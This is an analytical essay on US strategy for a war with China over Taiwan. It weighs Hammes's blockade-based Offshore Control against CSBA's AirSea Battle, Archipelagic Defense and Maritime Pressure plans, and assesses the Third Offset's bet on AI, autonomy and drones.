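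"Near impunity" seems too strong. CSBA itself thought a blockade might be decisive, citing Germany in the First World War and Japan in the Second, but both countries were also losing badly on the battlefield. *Blockade*, published by the naval affairs website CIMSEC, argues that successful blockades have mostly helped land campaigns and have not won wars by themselves. This is a reason not to rely only on the outer ring of Offshore Control. It is a weaker objection to the whole strategy, because Hammes also planned to defeat Chinese attacks on the allies.

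Hammes's theory also has an internal problem. He wanted to avoid threatening the Communist Party's hold on power, because that might lead to nuclear war. Yet in 2013 he reported that the Chinese side in recent war games could not find a way to break a distant blockade, and that this failure would probably end the Party's control of the country. Its remaining choices were to escalate massively or to declare victory and stop. Hammes expected the second, given China's record. But a blockade that worked this well could create the same fear of defeat that led teams playing China in the CSIS games to recommend using nuclear weapons. The fear would build more slowly, which is a real advantage, but the Party would still face defeat.

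Colby did concede one important point to Hammes, which was that the Pentagon should give the president some options that leave the mainland alone.

### What if China wins quickly?

A blockade takes months to hurt, and China might need much less time to seize Taiwan. Strategists use the term fait accompli for a seizure completed before the other side can respond. Hammes asked whether the United States would really fight a long war to drive Chinese forces off the island. He did not answer directly, but argued that Taiwan should prevent the landing with mines, mobile anti-ship missiles, submarines and air defences.

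This advice is sensible, but it makes Offshore Control depend on somebody else stopping the invasion. If Taiwan fell, China could end the war in the way Hammes envisions, by announcing that it had taught its enemies a lesson and ceasing to fight, and still keep the island. The blockade would then have to pressure Beijing into giving up territory it already held, which is much harder than pressuring it to abandon a failing attack.

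Blockade still has supporters. Commander Thomas Krasnicki's *Considering the Utility of Modern Blockade in a Protracted Conflict With China* (2024) won a prize in an essay competition run for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Beware the Allure of Blockade* reports that Ronny Jackson, a Republican congressman from Texas, has pushed for a Pentagon study of whether a blockade is feasible. It argues that a wartime blockade has a good deal of merit but warns that it would be "no silver bullet" in a Taiwan crisis.

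### CSBA's replies

CSBA first replied to a different blockade study, *Stranglehold*, by the analyst Sean Mirski (2013). Mirski judged a blockade viable only in a long war over vital interests, and only with the support of key regional powers. Russia is the obvious difficulty, since it shares a long border with China. Mirski wanted to combine a distant blockade with a close one, which stops ships near China's coast. In a shorter summary, Mirski also put more weight on oil than Hammes or CSBA did.

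Evan Braden Montgomery of CSBA called the study an important contribution but saw three limitations:

- Mirski should have analysed close and distant blockades separately, to show when each might be useful and how each could affect escalation.
- The United States could combine attacks on China's economy with attacks on its forces, but the result would depend on how far the two overlapped and which came first.
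- A blockade could cause unexpected trouble before, during and after the war.

Montgomery's second point is central to the dispute between Hammes and CSBA. If strikes come first, a blockade can no longer serve as the restrained option. If the blockade comes first, Washington can still add strikes later, but China will have had weeks to prepare. This seems a decent argument for starting with the blockade when nuclear risk is the main worry, but a poor one when an invasion fleet is already at sea.

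Andrew Krepinevich (2015) offered a fuller alternative in *How to Deter China*. He accepted that air strikes and blockades had a role in deterrence, but wanted the main goal to be denial, meaning convincing Beijing that an attack would fail. Under his plan, Archipelagic Defense, ground troops along the First Island Chain would fire at ships and aircraft from mobile launchers, lay mines in the straits and help local forces resist an invasion. He argued that troops ashore can store far more ammunition than a ship can, and shelter it in bunkers. They would also free aircraft and warships for jobs that ground troops cannot do.

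Michael Swaine (2015), in *The Real Challenge in the Pacific*, saw Archipelagic Defense as a replacement for AirSea Battle and perhaps a quiet admission of that concept's costs and risks. He described AirSea Battle as relying on pre-emptive strikes, but CSBA's version did not. He thought that both concepts, as well as Hammes's Offshore Control, would make China less secure and feed an arms race. He preferred a negotiated balance in which each side could block the other's attacks.

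Krepinevich (2017) said that *Archipelagic Defense*, the full version of his plan, built on AirSea Battle. He still wanted to strike radars, missile forces and air bases on the Chinese mainland, and he again assumed that nuclear deterrence would hold. He still expected a long war to favour the United States and its allies, but he thought relying on a blockade was riskier than defending the islands from the start. American forces could take a year or more to mobilise and return, and by then China would have missiles protecting whatever it had captured. He estimated that the United States and Japan might have to raise defence spending by 15 to 20 per cent.

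CSBA's *Tightening the Chain* (Mahnken, Sharp and colleagues, 2019) said that blockades and punishment strikes on mainland China would probably both be too slow to stop a fait accompli, and that either might escalate the war further than American and allied leaders would tolerate. Distance is a large part of the problem because an aircraft carrier leaving San Diego at full speed needs about a week to reach Japan.

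Mahnken and colleagues proposed a strategy called Maritime Pressure. Small units with anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles would already be on the islands, dispersed and hard to find, when the war began. Ships and aircraft further back would fill gaps in the line. They put the extra cost at $8 billion to $13 billion by 2024, and perhaps $30 billion or more in the longer run. To support the claim that China would struggle to find the launchers, they cited Biddle and Oelrich, who had questioned the need for deep strikes.

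### How much did CSBA concede?

CSBA conceded much to its critics about emphasis. The 2010 plan centred on the contest between sensors and sent stealth aircraft over China early. By 2019 the main task was to stop the invasion force at sea, and CSBA was warning that attacks on the mainland could escalate too far. Maritime Pressure also looks much like Hammes's two inner rings. He had proposed using the small islands between Japan and the Philippines for air and sea defence, and closing the waters inside them to Chinese shipping.

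It is still only a partial concession, because CSBA's 2019 warning was about punishment strikes, which aim to hurt China until it gives in. The strikes in AirSea Battle aimed to blind and suppress China's forces. Mahnken and colleagues also said in a footnote that they were not abandoning punishment, only shifting the balance towards denial, and they wanted ships and aircraft free to hit important parts of China's surveillance and supply systems. Missiles with enough range could also strike the mainland from the islands. Hammes would have ruled out such strikes, and an ally might hesitate to host the missiles.

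CSBA conceded very little on blockade. It had always wanted a blockade for a long war and still thought that a blockade could not stop a short one. Official priorities have moved toward CSBA's view. CSBA noted in a later commentary that Admiral Samuel Paparo, as commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, had testified that their job was to "thwart an invasion of Taiwan".

Two of CSBA's own analysts now think this focus on invasion has gone too far. In *Conquering Taiwan by Other Means*, Montgomery and Yoshihara (2025) argue that China might try to win without a landing. It could cut Taiwan off by sea and air, try to demoralize its leaders, and make nuclear threats to keep Japan and the United States out. The aim would be a political fait accompli, in which Taiwan gives in before anyone decides to help. Missiles on islands are less useful against this strategy, because there may be no invasion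 fleet to shoot at and perhaps nobody willing to fire first. Hammes's blockade would not obviously do better, since it needs Washington to commit to a long economic war just when China is trying to make it hesitate.

Montgomery and Yoshihara also argue that deterrence tends to hold when leaders expect a long, hard war and to fail when they expect a quick win. Hammes made nearly the same argument in 2013 as a reason to prefer a blockade.

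## Can AI and autonomy give the United States a lasting edge?

T.X. Hammes designed Offshore Control mostly around existing U.S. forces. In 2014, CSBA and the Pentagon looked instead for new technology to make up for China's large missile stock and its closeness to the likely battlefield. Planners call this an offset strategy, in which a country invests in making an opponent's strength matter less rather than in matching it.

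American officials usually cite two precedents. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter Soviet-bloc armies much larger than NATO's. In the 1970s, when the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, Defense Secretary Harold Brown backed stealth aircraft, better sensors and precision weapons that could hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. These weapons did very well against Iraq in 1991. But *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, written by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) for the research institute RAND, notes that it is hard to know whether either strategy would have worked in the war planners had in mind, because the Warsaw Pact never invaded western Europe.

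### CSBA's surveillance and strike network

Robert Martinage returned to CSBA after serving as acting under secretary of the Navy, the department's second-highest post. Soon afterward, in October, his *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (2014) proposed a "global surveillance and strike" network. It would draw on what he saw as lasting American strengths: unmanned systems and automation, long-range and stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare, and the engineering skill to make complicated systems work together.

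Martinage worried most about range. In a passage quoted in Air Force Magazine's *Aperture* column (Tirpak, 2014), he calculated that Chinese fighters could force American tanker aircraft to stay 750 to 1,000 nautical miles away. No American fighter could fly that far to a target and back without refuelling.

In Martinage's network, a stealthy drone would find a target inside defended airspace and send its position over a radio link that is hard to detect. Software would then choose the best available weapon. Attack drones would hunt mobile launchers, while crewed bombers would mostly hit fixed sites. Drones suit this hunting because crew fatigue doesn't limit their time in the air. The longest-flying American drones could already stay up for 30 to 40 hours without refuelling, and Martinage expected refuelling in the air to double that. Fighter pilots can fly for about ten hours, even with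 tankers.

He also argued that drones would save money. The Navy buys enough aircraft for all its carrier air wings, partly so that pilots can train at home. Drones do not need that practice, so he thought the Navy could buy about half as many and fly them less than half as often. He cited estimated savings of $16 billion to $56 billion over the life of a fleet. These figures came from an unpublished study by Northrop Grumman's Navy drone programme, which had an obvious interest in the result.

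The main purchases built on those in AirSea Battle:

- long-range stealth bombers, sooner and in larger numbers
- three new stealthy drones, one for surveillance and two for attack
- more missile space on submarines, plus undersea drones and weapon containers that could wait on the seabed
- lasers and electromagnetic guns for missile defence
- aircraft that could replace some satellite services

To pay for them, Martinage suggested buying fewer piloted fighters, possibly cancelling the Navy's F-35C, retiring at least one aircraft carrier, and cutting back on large warships and Army brigades. He did not expect the network to start working before the mid-2020s, even with a decade of steady political support.

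That support did not come. The bomber went ahead as the B-21, but in 2016 the Navy turned its planned carrier attack drone into a refuelling aircraft and kept the F-35C, so nobody has really tested Martinage's network.

### The Pentagon's Third Offset

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Pentagon's Third Offset in November 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, ran it. According to Gentile and colleagues, Work joined CSBA after leaving the Marine Corps in 2001 and rose from senior fellow to vice president before moving to the Navy in 2009. Martinage later served under him there.

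Work may also have helped shape the CSBA report. Aviation Week (2014) cited a source directly involved in producing it, who said that Work and his advisers had led the drafting. Martinage would "neither confirm nor deny" how far Work was involved. Pentagon officials told Tirpak that Work had strongly influenced the analysis.

But the two plans relied on different technologies. Martinage called the United States a world leader in AI, but he relied more on range, stealth and submarines. Work put AI and autonomy at the centre of his plan. RAND's history traces that emphasis largely to a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, rather than to CSBA.

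In *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work described "algorithmic warfare", in which the Pentagon would put narrow AI systems, under human supervision, into every part of a battle network. A sensor could recognise objects itself instead of sending all its raw data to an analyst. Other software would look for patterns and suggest plans to commanders, and weapons would coordinate their attacks. American forces could then act faster than an enemy and keep going when communications failed.

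Work accepted that the machines would make mistakes, but he thought they would still help if their decisions were faster than people's and no worse. This is reasonable for many tasks. In targeting, however, a force that attacks ten times as many targets at the same error rate makes ten times as many mistakes.

The 2026 Iran war shows both the speed and the danger of AI-assisted targeting. Project Maven, which Work's team had started as a way to analyse drone video, had become a much larger targeting system run on Palantir software. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but the Pentagon had not released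 its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Iran is also a much weaker opponent than China, so the campaign is weak evidence of how such a system would perform against an enemy attacking the network itself.

### How long would a lead last?

James Hasik of the National Defense University doubted that AI would give the United States a lasting advantage. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) pointed out that commercial companies rather than defence contractors were doing much of the best work, and that China could get the same commercial technology. He compared the Third Offset to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906. The ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany some hope of catching up.

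Hasik also thought AI might help China more than the United States. If accurate autonomous weapons become widely available, the side with large, concentrated targets suffers most, and American forces depend on ports, air bases, carriers and huge supply dumps.

In *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?*, published in War on the Rocks, Robert Haddick raised a related doubt about deterrence. Soviet leaders knew they were behind in the earlier contests, he argued, but Chinese leaders might not believe they were behind in software. If so, an American lead would not deter them much even if it existed.

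Work conceded much of this. He wrote that rivals would probably pursue the same methods and that the United States might not keep its advantage as long as before. He proposed continuing to work on the "offset after next". Staying slightly ahead in this way is worthwhile, but it is a more modest goal than a lasting edge.

These objections are weaker against Martinage, whose strategy relies on weapons such as quiet nuclear submarines and stealth bombers, which China cannot buy from software companies. The National Interest's *What America's Big New Defense Plan Gets Wrong* argued that copying a guided bomb is fairly easy, but making thousands of them and linking them to good sensors and command systems is much harder. It said there was little evidence that other countries had managed this. But the difficulty seems only to have delayed China. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant,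 a former aide to Work, said that China now has the world's leading missile force and the sensing and targeting networks to use it.

The American lead in AI itself is now short. The strongest public models are American, but the best downloadable models are Chinese and only some months behind. One reason, which Reuters examined in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), is that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

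Tighter controls on access to American models might widen the gap again if the US official is right, but they would help less if the others are right. Either way, a lead of months is far shorter than the roughly 25 years that the United States held a near-monopoly on precision strike, or the decade Martinage allowed for building his network.

The gap between the best models does not fully determine the military balance, however. An armed force that puts a slightly worse model into thousands of weapons may gain more than one that leaves a better model in the laboratory. In Ukraine, Grant said, drone teams retrain their software each night on combat footage collected that day. Engineers often release a fix for new jamming within 48 hours. Adapting this quickly might give the United States a durable advantage, but it would have to change how the Pentagon buys things, which has proved difficult.

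### Could the enemy break the network?

A force that depends on linked sensors and software gives its enemy more links to attack. Hasik used Future Combat Systems, an Army programme to connect 14 kinds of manned and unmanned systems, to show how hard such networks are to build. In 2008, after five years of work, independent reviewers still called the network's stability and growth an unresolved problem. The Pentagon cancelled the programme the next year.

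This objection applies directly to CSBA. Martinage expected his network to be "orders of magnitude more complex" than the Navy's existing ones, but he offered little evidence for his claim that the United States had the skills to build it. He did suggest starting with a few loosely connected regional networks and adding to them slowly. He also wanted backups for satellite navigation and communications, so that the failure of one part would not stop the whole system.

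CSBA gave a fuller answer in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), by Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm. They proposed replacing some large, expensive units with smaller ones, many of them unmanned, that commanders could combine in different ways. A human commander would set the task, and software would suggest which units should carry it out. Commanders would control whichever forces they could still reach, so the plan did not require a single network connecting everyone all the time. The plan also partly answered Hasik's complaint that the Pentagon had put too little effort into reorganising its forces around the new technology.

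The war in Ukraine gives this approach some support. Grant described how jamming had brought down thousands of drones, which led engineers and soldiers to put more software on board. A pilot watches live video, finds a target and taps it on a screen. The drone then locks on and steers itself for the last part of the flight, when jamming is usually worst. This kind of autonomy shortens the period in which jamming can succeed, but the pilot still needs a working link to find the target.

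### Cheap drones or costly aircraft?

Hammes thought the Pentagon was buying the wrong kind of weapon. In *The Future of Warfare* (2014) and *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), he argued that large numbers of small, smart, cheap weapons would increasingly beat small numbers of very expensive ones. He also argued that commercial drones, AI and 3D printing would put these weapons within reach of much smaller states.

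Haddick objected on economic grounds. Nuclear weapons had cost less than a huge standing army, and one precision bomb could replace a hundred or more ordinary ones. He could not find a similar saving in Work's list of AI projects. Martinage did offer a saving, but only compared with crewed aircraft. His stealthy, refuellable drones would still have been too expensive for the United States to lose in large numbers.

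Events have supported Hammes's argument. Grant, who had spent two years visiting Ukrainian front-line units, said that small drones and the mines they drop accounted for 90 per cent of destroyed vehicles. That is a rough estimate from soldiers, but the general picture is hard to dispute. Expensive aircraft are vulnerable too, at least on the ground. In June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from lorries near Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged long-range bombers.

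Grant did not see this as a defeat for the Third Offset. He said Work had wanted cheap autonomous weapons all along, because hypersonic missiles cost too much to buy in large numbers. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), Bajraktari, another former aide, said two newer ideas carried out Work's vision. Replicator was a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and "Hellscape" was a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invaded.

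Both men helped to run the Third Offset, so it is unsurprising that they see its influence in what came later. Replicator also fell short of its goal. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

Distance also limits how far lessons from Ukraine apply to the Pacific. The small drones that Grant described work over tens of kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and Guam is thousands of kilometres away. Cheap drones could help defenders already on Taiwan, much like the island-based missiles in CSBA's later plans. American forces further back would need larger, more expensive drones with more fuel, or an expensive ship or aircraft to carry the small ones forward. This leaves a role for Martinage's long-range aircraft, though probably a smaller one than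 he wanted.

China could also use cheap drones, and it has the factories to make them in enormous numbers. Bajraktari argued that drones let the United States field a large force without matching China ship for ship. That approach works best while China has the harder job of crossing the water. It would not give the United States an advantage if the contest were only over who could build more drones.

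### How would the technology win the war?

Hasik's last objection was that the Third Offset had no theory of victory. Citing Hammes, he preferred a distant blockade because it needed no technological leap.

Work's former aides answered this in different ways. Grant said that the Third Offset "was a competitive strategy, not a military strategy", meant to make the Pentagon concentrate on China. He asked what other advantage the critics had in mind for a force that would be outnumbered and far from home. Bajraktari said that the Third Offset did have a theory of victory, which was to convince China that American forces could stop an attack before it succeeded. Grant's answer is more persuasive, since Work's programme was mainly about what to develop and not about how a particular war should end, but in giving it he also concedes Hasik's point.

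Martinage took a similar line in *The Third Offset Strategy in Historical Context* (Small Wars Journal, 2015), where he said he aimed only to restore America's ability to send conventional forces overseas. His report had gone further. Under its plan, if China invaded Taiwan, American forces would attack the troops and supplies crossing the strait, and could also start sinking Chinese warships wherever they were. Washington would then offer Beijing a face-saving way to stop, and threaten worse if it refused.

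That is a theory of victory, though a thin one, and its face-saving exit resembles Hammes's. But Martinage also kept the option of striking airfields and mobile missiles in China, which he admitted would carry more risk of escalation. When the interviewer asked whether threatening such targets would tempt an enemy to strike first, he replied that vulnerable American bases and ships already created that temptation. Better protection would reduce it. This is a good argument for dispersal and longer range, but it does not address China's fears for its own forces.

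### What the Pentagon's programme achieved

Gentile and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the Third Offset had not produced weapons that offset Chinese and Russian strengths during its short life, and that it was too early to say whether it ever would. But they credited it with helping to turn the Pentagon's attention to China and to commercial technology. The 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of the Third Offset's ideas, including an emphasis on AI and autonomy.

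The historians relied heavily on interviews with Work and his colleagues, and they acknowledged that they could not prove a direct link between the Third Offset and the 2018 strategy. Other officials were already moving in the same direction. Still, Elbridge Colby, who worked on that strategy, told the historians the Pentagon could not have written it without the Third Offset.

Bajraktari said that AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming were still the right technologies, and that the Pentagon now had to move from "inventing" to "fielding" them. He does not think the United States needs to look for another technological revolution.
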